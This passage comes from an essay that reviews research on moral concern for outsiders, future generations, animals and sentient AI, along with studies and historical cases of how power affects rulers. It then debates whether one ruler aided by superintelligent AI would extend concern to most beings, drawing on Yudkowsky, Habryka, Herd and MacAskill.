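Syropoulos and colleagues call this pattern "impartial intergenerational beneficence", but it is impartial only between future generations. It doesn't require anyone to treat future people like people alive today, and few seem to. In one study, 791 participants also rated future generations on an adapted version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale and divided 100 points of moral concern:

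| | Impartial participants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of insiders (0 to 3) | 2.73 | 2.67 |
| Rating of future generations (0 to 3) | 1.51 | 0.89 |
| Points for insiders | 61 | 70 |
| Points for future generations | 8 | 4 |

Even the people most concerned about the future gave insiders more than seven times as many points as all future generations together.

The last study tested whether the ratings predict effort. Participants searched pages of two-digit numbers for those with an odd first digit and an even second digit. Each page they finished earned 10 to 30 cents for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work to protect humanity's future. Impartial participants finished an average of 3.25 pages and the others 2.08 (*d* = 0.33). So the ratings did predict effort, but participants gave up only some time, and their average concern for the future explained just 4% of the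 variation in pages finished.

Another way to measure concern is to ask how far into the future it extends. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026), one group of Americans marked which of the next 50 generations, each 25 years long, belonged in their moral circle. The researchers report in The Conversation (2026) that the average was about 28 generations, or 700 years. A second group guessed that the average American would include about 21. The two groups totaled 1,000 people. People's own answers were lower, at 16 or 17 generations, when the question was how far ahead society and government should look in making decisions.

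The average would be 28 generations if half of the participants marked all 50 and the other half marked only six, so it doesn't mean that most people's concern ends in 700 years. Because the list stopped at 50, someone whose concern ends after 1,250 years would give the same answer as someone whose concern never ends. Participants could also place a generation inside the circle if they had any concern for it, however slight.

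### Evidence from other countries

Stated willingness to sacrifice for future generations varies considerably between countries. In a survey described in The Good Lobby's *How much are we willing to sacrifice to protect future generations interests*, the percentage of people who rated their willingness at 5 or higher ranged from 52% in South Korea to 83% in China. Yet in the Global Universalism Survey, people in China gave outsiders some of the smallest shares anywhere. A possible explanation is that many people take "future generations" to mean their own descendants or their nation's. If so, high scores may partly reflect loyalty to an ingroup that includes people not yet born.

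A few minutes of thought can also change the answers. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) tested appeals to people's responsibility for future generations in two experiments and a replication across five countries, with a total of 8,775 participants. Some participants imagined themselves in a leadership role. In *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries*, a summary for the general public, Syropoulos (2025) writes that brief, inexpensive exercises like these can widen the moral circle. That is encouraging if the change lasts, but views that shift this easily could shift back, and participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

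### What Americans say about sentient AI

The longest-running survey on artificial minds is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), run by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants to expand the moral circle. It has put the same 86 questions to five separate, nationally representative samples of between 1,099 and 1,344 American adults. The latest results, from November 2026, are in the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) and in Gault (2026), in *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*:

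| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Support welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48% | 37% |
| Support a global ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 69% |
| Sentient AIs will be harmful to humans | 69% | 82% |
| Some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |

Support for legal rights for AI fell from 38% in 2023 to 31% in 2026. Growing fear is a likelier explanation for the drop in concern than growing skepticism about AI minds alone. As many people think some AI is already sentient as in 2021, and the tendency to see AI as having feelings rose until 2023, then returned to its starting level. Fear grew as concern fell, but because the surveys sampled different people each time, they can't show that fear caused the decline.

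*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes public opinion as shifting in a way that could bring major social changes, and suggests that growing belief in AI consciousness could lead people to think AI systems matter morally. The AIMS results from the United States suggest the opposite.

Some answers that look hostile are ambiguous. People might support a ban on sentient AI because they fear it or because they don't want anyone to create beings that could suffer. In 2026, 85% also wanted AI to be subservient to humans, and many of them must have been among the 64% who said sentient AIs deserve respect. Someone like Ada could hold both views if she gave artificial minds a little weight and still wanted people in charge.

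### Minds that might not be there

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI systems that can perceive and feel, including pleasure and pain. The survey took place in May 2024. The median estimates of the chance that such a system exists were:

| | 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% |
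| Public | 5% | 30% | 60% |

Only 6% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation didn't mention consciousness, so the sample is unlikely to consist mainly of people with a special interest in it.

Respondents also said how confident they would have to be that an AI had experiences before giving it any moral consideration. The median was 65% among researchers and 67% among the public. Combined with the forecasts, these thresholds imply that a typical respondent in 2034 would still give AI no consideration unless the evidence had become stronger than they expected. Someone who instead multiplied weight by probability, as Grace does with future lives, would give an AI with a 30% chance of having experiences 30% of the weight it would get if they were certain. Under the threshold approach, people who care about minds of every kind could treat billions of them as Ben would because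 they weren't sure enough that those minds had experiences.

Even when Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to consider an AI that they were confident had experiences, both groups were divided over whether to protect its welfare for its own sake. They supported protecting it much less than protecting animals or the environment, and about as much as protecting businesses. Large majorities, however, thought it should be accountable for its actions and treat others well. Martínez and Winter (2021) found a similar ranking in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*. About a third of their participants would grant sentient AI legal personhood and the right to have its interests heard in court in at least some cases, the lowest share for any group in the study. Corporations were the only group that participants wanted to give less legal protection.

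### Why these answers are unstable

Most people have known foreigners and animals all their lives, but many have hardly thought about artificial minds. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 38% weren't sure whether sentient AI existed and 40% weren't sure whether it was possible. Dreksler and colleagues say their respondents' answers might change, in part because many had thought little about the subject before.

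Answers also depend on who responds. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the AIMS questions to their usual sample and to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). They used Prolific's "representative" option, but the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Among Prolific users, 57% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the usual sample. Prolific users also showed less moral concern for AI. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of this gap, so researchers can't easily correct for it. Syropoulos and colleagues also recruited all their participants through Prolific, so the figure of one in five may not hold for Americans in general.

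Wording seems to matter even more. Dreksler and colleagues also recruited their public sample through Prolific in 2024, yet only 31% agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed. They offered a neutral answer, whereas AIMS excludes people with no opinion from its percentages. But even among their respondents who took a side, only 43% supported a ban, compared with 57% in AIMS. The AIMS wording, "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", may bring to mind science fiction, while "subjective experience" sounds more academic.

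Finally, none of these surveys required anyone to give something up for an AI. The 51% support for welfare standards is therefore comparable to the Iranians' almost unanimous endorsement of animal welfare, though much less widespread.

### What predicts concern for artificial minds

The most obvious predictor of moral concern for an AI is the belief that it has experiences. Dreksler and colleagues cite research in which people's judgments about the moral status of humans, animals and robots depend strongly on whether they think the being can feel. As with animals, though, this belief isn't enough by itself to produce moral concern.

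People also tend to care more about artificial beings that resemble humans. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a study in which more than 1,000 people compared artificial beings with different features and judged which would be worse to harm. Having a humanlike body and behaving kindly and cooperatively had the largest effects. People with these preferences could easily care about a friendly robot that feels nothing while ignoring a program that suffers on a server. The digital people in Newberry's estimate might have no visible bodies.

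The role of experience with AI is less clear. Gault writes that people dislike AI more as they interact with it more, and fear has grown as AI has spread. But Pauketat and colleagues found that individuals with more exposure to AI showed more moral concern for it. Both can be true if news about lost jobs and AI risks has made everyone warier, including the people who use AI most. AIMS and the public survey by Dreksler and colleagues sampled only Americans, so they can't show whether people elsewhere have reacted the same way.

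### Does concern for different outsiders go together?

The evidence suggests that a ruler's treatment of foreigners would reveal only a little about how he would treat future people and artificial minds, because one kind of concern does not reliably come with the others. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) examines moral regard across both time and social distance. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) report that people who give the far future high priority also tend to show more concern for present-day outgroups and nature.

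In the 2025 study with 791 participants, concern for future generations correlated modestly with concern for human outgroups (.25) and for nature (.33). If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of .25 means that someone in the upper half for concern about outgroups has about a 58% chance of being in the upper half for concern about the future, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Part of this link may come from people who give high ratings to everything. When participants had only 100 points to divide, those who were impartial between future generations gave significantly more than the rest to nature, but not to outgroups.

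Political views are weakly linked to concern for artificial minds. Martínez and Winter found that liberals were more willing than conservatives to protect sentient AI. But the Prolific users in Pauketat and colleagues' comparison cared less about AI than the usual sample, even though they were more liberal, more often vegetarian and more familiar with AI, all of which might suggest wider concern.

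## People with power: experiments and historical cases

What ordinary people say and do is only indirect evidence about a ruler, because holding power might change a person, and the people who win power might already differ from everyone else. Psychologists can test the first possibility by randomly giving some participants a little power and comparing them with the rest. The second is harder to test, since few people ever rule a country and nobody chooses them at random.

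### Perspective and compassion

In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to recall either having power over someone or being in someone else's power. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. An E that looked correct to an onlooker suggested that the student had taken the onlooker's point of view. Of those who had recalled having power, 33% drew an E that looked backwards to an onlooker, compared with 12% of the others.

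This well-known result has not held up. In *Many Labs 3* (2016), Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues repeated ten psychology experiments with 2,696 students in 20 participant pools and 737 people online. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists this one as a failed replication. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reports an overall odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 means no effect, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. The original percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 if the comparison is reversed, and both are far outside that interval.

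Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, studied concern more directly. They put 118 undergraduates into pairs of strangers, who took turns describing something that had caused them great pain. Among listeners who felt they had little power in their relationships, distress and compassion rose with the speaker's distress (standardized slopes of .36 and .31). Among those who felt powerful, neither did (−.02 and −.19, both indistinguishable from zero). The powerful listeners judged the speaker's distress about as accurately as the others, but they were less interested in getting to know the speaker, and this seemed to explain much of the difference. If so, telling a powerful person about other people's suffering may not make them much more concerned.

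However, the students rated their own power, so the result may reflect the kind of person who feels powerful. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* describes a replication of a related experiment that tried to induce the feeling. The replication, with 265 people, found no significant difference between the powerful and powerless conditions. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, in *Low power individuals in social power research*, add that many experiments on power have no neutral group, so they can't show which group has changed when powerful and powerless people differ.

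The broader theory behind this research, that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act with less restraint, has better support. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis covering 269,534 participants, supports it. But less restraint may make people act more readily on kind impulses as well as selfish ones.

Zhu, He and Sun (2024) pooled 106 results on whether feeling powerful makes people more helpful, from experiments with 14,871 participants. On average, feeling powerful made almost no difference (an effect size of −0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.11). It increased helping considerably when other people could see the help (0.75). When nobody could see it, the estimate was negative (−0.37) but not quite statistically significant. Each of these two estimates relies on 13 or fewer results. They suggest that powerful people help partly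 for the sake of their reputation, so a ruler who no longer cared what anyone thought of him might help less.

*Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports evidence against that reading. In experiments with 824 people, those in powerful roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to help someone or prevent harm when doing so would hurt their own reputation. In a further study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave more in an anonymous dictator game.

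### Leaders who could take from their followers

Most of these experiments asked people to remember or imagine power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave business students in Switzerland real control over other people's pay. They randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders, each with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or take 50 extra points at a total loss to followers of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which paid them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader chose an option that hurt the followers:

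| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but the leaders may have cared about their followers as much as before. With three followers, the loss of 60 points came to only 20 each, which may have seemed less harsh. The fourth option also tripled what the leader could gain. Someone who feels equally guilty about taking any sum might refuse 50 points but take 150. Both explanations apply to rulers too, since they can spread losses over millions of people and gain far more than a student can.

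In a second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. When asked beforehand what a responsible leader should do, only about 3% of participants chose the option that hurt followers. Of the leaders who had rejected that option, 47% of those whose power stayed low never used it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who received more followers and then the more lucrative option. Most of the change came with the more lucrative option, which fits the temptation explanation. Students who scored higher on honesty took less at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of added power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone.

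*Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, from the University of Melbourne, describes an experiment with 206 people that also involved testosterone. The experimenters told everyone that they had the best leadership score but made only half of them "boss". The researchers think that power leads to abuse by making people more narcissistic.

How a leader gets the job may also matter. In a laboratory experiment, the economists Drazen and Ozbay found that elected leaders acted more for others' benefit than appointed ones, and they suggest that the elected leaders were repaying the people who chose them. Evidence from actual politicians is rarer. In Zambia, those who had narrowly won an election reciprocated more in money games than those who had narrowly lost. Narrow winners and losers should be similar people, so holding office probably caused the difference. This tendency to reciprocate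 may also lead politicians to return corrupt favors.

The students' position was very unlike a ruler's. They held power for minutes or hours over people much like themselves, and they had no rivals, flatterers or armies. None of the experiments gave anyone a choice between insiders and outsiders, so they are more relevant to selfishness than to the breadth of moral concern.

### The preferences of future elites

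Economists have also studied students who are likely to become powerful. *Economic Inequality* (2015), an article in Harvard Law School's *The Practice*, describes an experiment by Raymond Fisman and colleagues with 208 Yale law students and 309 Americans aged 40 or younger. Participants divided money with a stranger while the cost of giving varied. Nearly 80% of the law students cared more about raising the total than about equality, compared with just under half of the other Americans. The law students were also more often selfish, although Democrats outnumbered Republicans among them by more than ten to one.

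Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, note that a later attempt to replicate this result failed. To keep selfishness out of the choices, they had 271 Cornell MBA students divide money between two other people, a worker who had won $6 and one who had nothing. When a coin flip had decided the winner, the students moved 32% of the money to the loser, while Americans in a comparable study moved 42%, according to Preuss and colleagues' own summary. When half of any money moved was lost on the way, the students moved about 45% less, while such costs hardly affect the general public's choices.

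People can accept inequality without caring about fewer beings. Someone who gave every person on Earth equal weight might still object to destroying half the money. Privilege is also not a reliable sign of selfishness. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* that people of higher social class are slightly more generous and cooperative than others.

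### Do callous people and fanatics reach power more often?

Bendahan and colleagues point out that corrupt officials are poor evidence that power corrupts, because corrupt people may be the ones who seek office. That possibility is just as troubling when the question is about rulers. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled research on psychopathic traits, which include callousness, and found that people with more of them were slightly more likely to become leaders (a correlation of about .07). However, most of these leaders held ordinary positions.

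Even a weak correlation between callousness and success at gaining power matters more at the very top. Suppose both traits follow bell curves, and a ruler is one in a million for success. If the two correlate at .07, the ruler has a 2.3% chance of being among the most callous 1% of people. If they correlate at .3, the chance is about 17%. Nobody knows the correlation for heads of state, and it surely depends on how they gain power. Coups and civil wars favor people who are willing to kill rivals, elections favor those who can at least appear to care, and inheritance depends only on birth.

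Nai and Toros (2020), in *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen*, compared experts' ratings of autocrats with their ratings of other politicians who had run for office. The autocrats scored higher on psychopathy and narcissism and lower on agreeableness. But the sample included few autocrats, and experts who disapprove of a politician's rule may rate his character more harshly.

There is even less systematic evidence on sadism. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors*, argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had strongly malevolent traits. Their examples show that such people can become rulers. To show that sadists do so more often than others, researchers would also have to count the sadists who sought power and failed, and the rulers who aren't remembered as cruel.

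A fanatic can do as much harm without being callous in private life. Former students remembered Pol Pot as a gentle teacher, yet his government caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people in less than four years. Fanatics may have an advantage in revolutions, because they take risks that others won't and attract followers who will die for the cause. But they have also often failed, and no one has measured the advantage.

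### Five cases

Historians know far more about what rulers did than about what they felt. It therefore helps to ask what limited each ruler, as well as whom he protected:

| | Limits on their power | Whom they protected | Whom they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashoka (India, about 268–232 BCE) | Few apart from distance and his religion | Subjects, travelers, many animals | People he had deported, forest peoples who resisted |
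| Tokugawa Tsunayoshi (Japan, 1680–1709) | Few while he lived | Dogs, other animals, abandoned children | People who broke his animal laws |
| Leopold II (Belgium and the Congo, until 1908) | Parliament and voters in Belgium, almost none in the Congo | Belgians, to some extent | The Congolese |
| Russian serf owners (until 1861) | Weak laws, fear of revolt | Their families and fellow nobles | Serfs |
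| Nazi leaders (1933–1945) | Few within Germany | Animals, Germans they considered racially fit | Jews, Roma, disabled people and many others |

Ashoka is the most encouraging case. In an inscription, he expressed remorse for conquering Kalinga, on India's east coast, where he reported 100,000 people killed and 150,000 deported. Other inscriptions describe medical care for people and animals and wells along the roads, and list species that nobody may kill. But he kept Kalinga, announced no return of the deported, retained the death penalty and reminded forest peoples that he could still punish them. The inscriptions are also his own account of his kindness, and it is unclear how widely officials enforced them.

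The shogun Tsunayoshi, whose moral concern was much broader than his subjects', enforced his Laws of Compassion. His government built kennels for tens of thousands of stray dogs at the townspeople's expense, and exiled or executed some people who killed animals. It also ordered help for abandoned infants and sick travelers. His successor repealed most of the animal laws soon after Tsunayoshi died.

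In Belgium, Leopold shared power with a parliament, but from 1885 he also ruled the Congo Free State, which was effectively his personal property. His agents there took hostages, burned villages and killed people to force the Congolese to collect rubber. Estimates of the population loss range from about one million to ten million, and there was no reliable census. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold behaved differently because he needed many people's support in Belgium and hardly anyone's in the Congo. That is plausible, but Leopold, who never visited the Congo, may also have cared less about Africans. Either way, his decent rule in Belgium did not predict how he would treat people who could not resist him.

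Russia had around 100,000 serf owners by the 1850s, a much larger sample of people with near-absolute power than any list of kings. Most had inherited their power, so selection for ruthlessness can't explain their behavior. They lived off forced labor, and a few did far worse. A court found that the noblewoman Darya Saltykova had killed 38 serfs, and Catherine the Great imprisoned her in 1768. A law of 1803 let owners free whole villages, but over the next half-century they freed fewer than 2% of serfs this way, often in return for payment.

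These facts fit Herd's view that the nobles gave serfs' interests a little weight, but they also fit the view that many nobles gave them none. Freeing serfs was expensive, so owners of either kind would have refused. The case can't show what the nobles would have done if helping serfs had cost them almost nothing.

The Nazi government passed an animal protection law in November 1933 that banned tormenting animals unnecessarily. Hermann Göring had already threatened to send people who experimented on animals to concentration camps, although the final law allowed experiments under license. The same government murdered about six million Jews, and its doctors performed deadly experiments on prisoners. Not all of its concern for animals was sincere. An earlier law on slaughter also served to ban kosher butchering, and in 1942 the government forbade Jews to keep pets. But the case shows that people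 can care about animals without caring about all humans, so concern doesn't have to spread outward in order from family to humanity to animals. The Nazis also went beyond Ben's indifference to the foreigner. Like Carl, they were willing to give up resources to do harm, and they used trains and guards that they needed for the war to murder Jews.

### Has the moral circle widened?

Five cases can't establish a trend. Singer argued in 1981 that reasoning pushes people toward wider concern, because someone who defends a claim to others has to offer reasons they could accept, and those reasons usually apply to outsiders too. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker collected evidence that violence has declined over the long run, and attributed the decline partly to reason, along with stronger states and trade. But less violence need not mean more concern, since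 Ben would stop robbing foreigners if the police began to protect them, even if he cared no more about them than before.

The abolition of slavery is among the best evidence that moral concern can widen. Slavery was legal across most of the world in 1750 and is legal almost nowhere now. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trades, which Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate cost about 1.8% of national income a year. Few governments have spent so much on outsiders. But when Parliament freed the slaves in most British colonies, it paid their owners £20 million in compensation and gave the freed slaves no money.

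Groups have also lost standing after gaining it. Jews had equal rights throughout Germany from 1871 and lost their citizenship rights in 1935. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution designed to exclude them. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that modern people no longer extend moral concern to some beings their ancestors honored, such as gods and the dead. Someone who thinks those beings don't exist, or can't be harmed, will see this as a change in beliefs, not a loss of concern.

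Animals are the hardest case for the claim. The moral circle has widened to include them in law and in what people say. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries now have much broader ones. Yet people confine far more animals than they did in the early 1960s and kill roughly ten times as many land animals for food each year, while the human population has less than tripled.

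### Conscience, pressure and cost

Many excluded groups gained standing partly by force, not just because the powerful came to care about them, so their gains are weaker grounds for optimism about a ruler. Enslaved people in Haiti overthrew slavery themselves in the 1790s. Up to 60,000 enslaved people joined a revolt in Jamaica that began in December 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation. In 1856, Alexander II of Russia told nobles that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. Russia had also just lost the Crimean War, which convinced many officials that serfdom was holding the country back.

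Most historians now accept that abolition was costly for Britain, so a fall in the cost of giving up slavery explains less than people once thought. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery as its sugar colonies declined. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable when Britain banned it. Cost mattered more for working animals. Tractors and cars ended the hard labor of millions of horses, though mainly because people stopped breeding horses.

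Conscience played a large part in British abolition, but it was mostly the conscience of ordinary people rather than of rulers. About 390,000 people, few of whom could vote, signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, persuaded in part by formerly enslaved writers such as Olaudah Equiano. Parliament took another 15 years to ban the trade. Animals can't write petitions or revolt, so they have depended on human sympathy and on how much people must give up to spare them. When their protection rested on a single ruler's sympathy, as in Tsunayoshi's Japan, the next ruler could remove it.

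## Would one ruler's concern reach most beings?

People who think rule by one person could turn out well expect advanced AI to make the ruler completely safe from rivals and give him centuries to reconsider his values. No ruler in history has had either, so history can test only parts of their case.

### What extrapolated volition means

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what goal to give a superintelligent AI, introduced the idea with an example. A man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

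Extrapolation can also do more than supply missing facts. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, though Fred's real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. This reasoning depends on Fred already wishing he hated less, so it would not remove a murder from the volition of a man who was proud of his hatred.

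The result may also depend on chance or on choices the person hasn't made yet, which Yudkowsky calls "spread." A critic of the optimistic view imagines a Hitler with godlike abilities. He might drop his antisemitism if he first learned enough history and economics to see that Jews had not caused Germany's troubles, but he might make it permanent if he learned to edit his own mind before then.

Rule by one person lacks two safeguards in Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate humankind as a whole. First, the procedure would account for how people influence one another as they mature, rather than predicting who each person would become if they made every decision alone. Second, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so people who care deeply about animals might protect them even if most others were indifferent.

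Yudkowsky also worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be nice after reflection, in which case the majority might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture minds. He thought this unlikely, but if it were true, a ruler picked at random would have an 80% chance of coming from that majority.

### Cruelty that serves a purpose

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka argues that dictators are cruel mostly because their position requires it. A dictator who depends on a small circle of supporters must buy them off, crush rivals and fake elections, whether or not he enjoys it. If his power were secure, he would no longer have those reasons to be cruel. Habryka also thinks that people exaggerate how evil enemy leaders are, and that the climb to power selects mainly for competence.

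Herd adds that past rulers were frightened and badly informed. Most monarchs risked death or torture if they lost power, and their advisers had strong reasons to flatter them. Herd thinks many more people have died under dictatorships from mismanagement than from malice. One Soviet party chief promised to triple his region's meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed in later years. A ruler with an honest and very capable AI would not believe such a promise or need to fear a coup.

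Fear and bad information explain a lot of cruelty, but not all of it. The Nazi leaders diverted resources from the war to murder people who posed no threat to them. A commenter on Habryka's essay points out that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal as the checks on their power disappeared. Herd holds that no historical ruler was ever truly secure. That may be right, but then no historical case can confirm the prediction.

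Other commenters think that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, or believe that a just world has to include punishment. A believer who wants sinners to suffer in hell might keep that wish after losing his faith, and might decide that he should use his new godlike powers to carry it out. In *Alignment to Evil*, tetraspace mentions a finding that a tenth of people say they want to create a hell with eternal suffering. This isn't strong evidence, because the share was reportedly about the same in the United States, Britain and Pakistan. The shares would probably differ if the answers came from religious conviction, so some respondents may have been joking.

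Habryka's main reply is that revenge is limited in scale. Someone who hates Bob can torture Bob, which is terrible, but it leaves the rest of the universe free for other things. To ruin the whole future, he would have to want trillions of copies of Bob to suffer. Habryka puts the chance that Putin values torture for its own sake at about 3%. One commenter answers that no amount of suffering satisfies obsessive hatred. A person like that might also avoid any reflection that could soften him, since softening would benefit Bob. Habryka grants that such hatred could survive reflection but expects most people to see it as a malfunction and want to be rid of it.

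A ruler who enjoys dominance might also accept a substitute without victims. One commenter suggests asking whether a person would still want something if it stopped feeling good. People stop watching a film they don't enjoy, but parents go on caring for a child even when it makes them miserable. If dominating others is like watching the film, a convincing simulation with nobody inside it would satisfy the ruler. The commenter thinks dominance probably is like the film, but would rather not risk the world on being right.

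Herd treats a person as basically good if their goodwill toward others outweighs their wish to hurt them, and guesses that this is true of about 99% of people. But goodwill toward some beings doesn't cancel cruelty toward others, because it doesn't help those it excludes. The Nazi government, for example, protected animals while it murdered millions of people.

### How bad the bad cases would have to be

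Habryka's central claim is a comparison. Putin's extrapolated volition would probably produce a better future than an empty universe would be, and a better one than the extrapolated volition of a random nonhuman mammal or of a current language model left to its own devices. (Habryka would still prefer that many people's values shape the future.)

Whether a gamble on one ruler beats an empty universe depends on how bad the bad outcomes are as well as how likely they are. Call the value of a good future 1 and the value of an empty one 0, and suppose a bad future has a value of −*X*. If the chance of a bad future is *b*, the gamble is worth taking as long as

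*X* < (1 − *b*) / *b*

If the chance of the bad future is 1%, the lower end of Herd's estimate, the gamble is better than emptiness unless the bad future is more than 99 times as bad as the good one is good. At 10%, the upper end, that limit falls to 9 times.

People disagree about *X* at least as much as about *b*. One commenter on Habryka's essay would rather have no new future than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows. Habryka would accept some number of flourishing lives as compensation. Another commenter would choose extinction over rule by Putin, and a third would rather gamble on a virtuous AI. Studies of how much people care about others can help estimate *b*, but they can't determine how much suffering a good future can outweigh.

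### Would a ruler reflect at all?

People's lives would depend on what a ruler actually did, which may have little to do with what he would want after long reflection. Habryka concedes that most worlds in which Putin gained such power would go much worse than the one in the essay, where Putin has an AI good enough to keep him from foolish mistakes.

Herd expects time to do much to broaden a ruler's concern. A ruler with centuries ahead of him would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and he would probably ask his AI whether they had a point. If he wanted flattery, he would have to order it, and he would remember doing so. Herd predicts that most people in his position would eventually give everyone else a good deal of freedom and wealth while keeping plenty for their own projects.

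Herd's opponent in a published debate replies that rulers have always wanted yes-men and will demand an AI that doesn't second-guess them. A ruler can also accept the truth on some subjects and reject it on others. As tetraspace notes, Stalin backed the biologist Trofim Lysenko and fired geneticists, which held back Soviet agriculture, but he hired competent physicists and got the atomic bomb. A ruler might want honest advice about threats to his power but not about his morals.

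William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), doubt that most people want advice about what they would value after long moral reflection. Suppose you suspect that, after countless years of such reflection, you could no longer justify putting your partner ahead of strangers. You would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Politicians similarly choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. Even a ruler who listened might not be persuaded, because an argument that would convince him after a million years of thought might not convince him in an afternoon. They compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

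Habryka finds it hard to imagine a competent man staying the same for thousands of years. Such a man would want to live longer and become smarter, and he would be unlikely to reverse either change. But he could become much better at getting what he wants without questioning whether he should want it. He might deliberately lock in his present values, because any change to them looks like a loss when judged by those values. A devout ruler might do this to protect his faith. Herd thinks few people would, since it means giving up the freedom to change their minds.

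Comfort could also remove the ruler's reasons to reflect. One participant in a discussion of the debate compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces no difficulty unless he requests one. The child could begin growing up with a single request, but he might never make it, or he might first ask for something that changed him for the worse.

The Global Universalism Survey also gives little reason to hope that reflection alone would widen a ruler's concern, since people favored insiders only slightly less when asked to do what was morally right.

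### Would different rulers reach the same answer?

If everyone who reflected long enough arrived at the same good values, it would hardly matter who ruled. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a great future through such reflection.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely. People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any goal. A rich enough ruler would have to decide what to use them for. Someone who cares only about pleasure might fill the universe with minds in uniform bliss, while someone who thinks people should get what they want might see those minds as barely alive. They compare moral views to people who set out from the same spot. After ten meters the people are still close together, whichever way they went, but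 after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction has taken them far apart.

The argument doesn't depend on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may strike most people as strange, and a ruler could learn them without caring, or refuse to learn them for fear that he would start to care. If there aren't, people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting have no obvious reason to arrive at the same values. Some version of common human values could still survive, such as a wish for other people to be happy. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking whether the future would achieve most of the value it could, which requires much more than decency.

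### Beings who depend on the ruler's sympathy

Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that an AI that extrapolates the volition of all humankind would still put animals and artificial minds at risk, because their interests would count only as far as humans came to care about them. If the first company to build a superintelligent AI had it follow the extrapolated volition of the company's chief executive, everyone else's interests would count only as far as the chief executive came to care about them. That might go well, but most people would object to taking the risk. Under a single ruler, almost all humans would face this risk along with animals and artificial minds.

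Moret expects the excluded animals to fare worse than the excluded humans, because people care more about beings similar to themselves. People already cause animals enormous suffering to enjoy their meals slightly more. If the chief executive had a record of treating other humans that way, few people would trust his volition, even if he promised to reflect for a long time.

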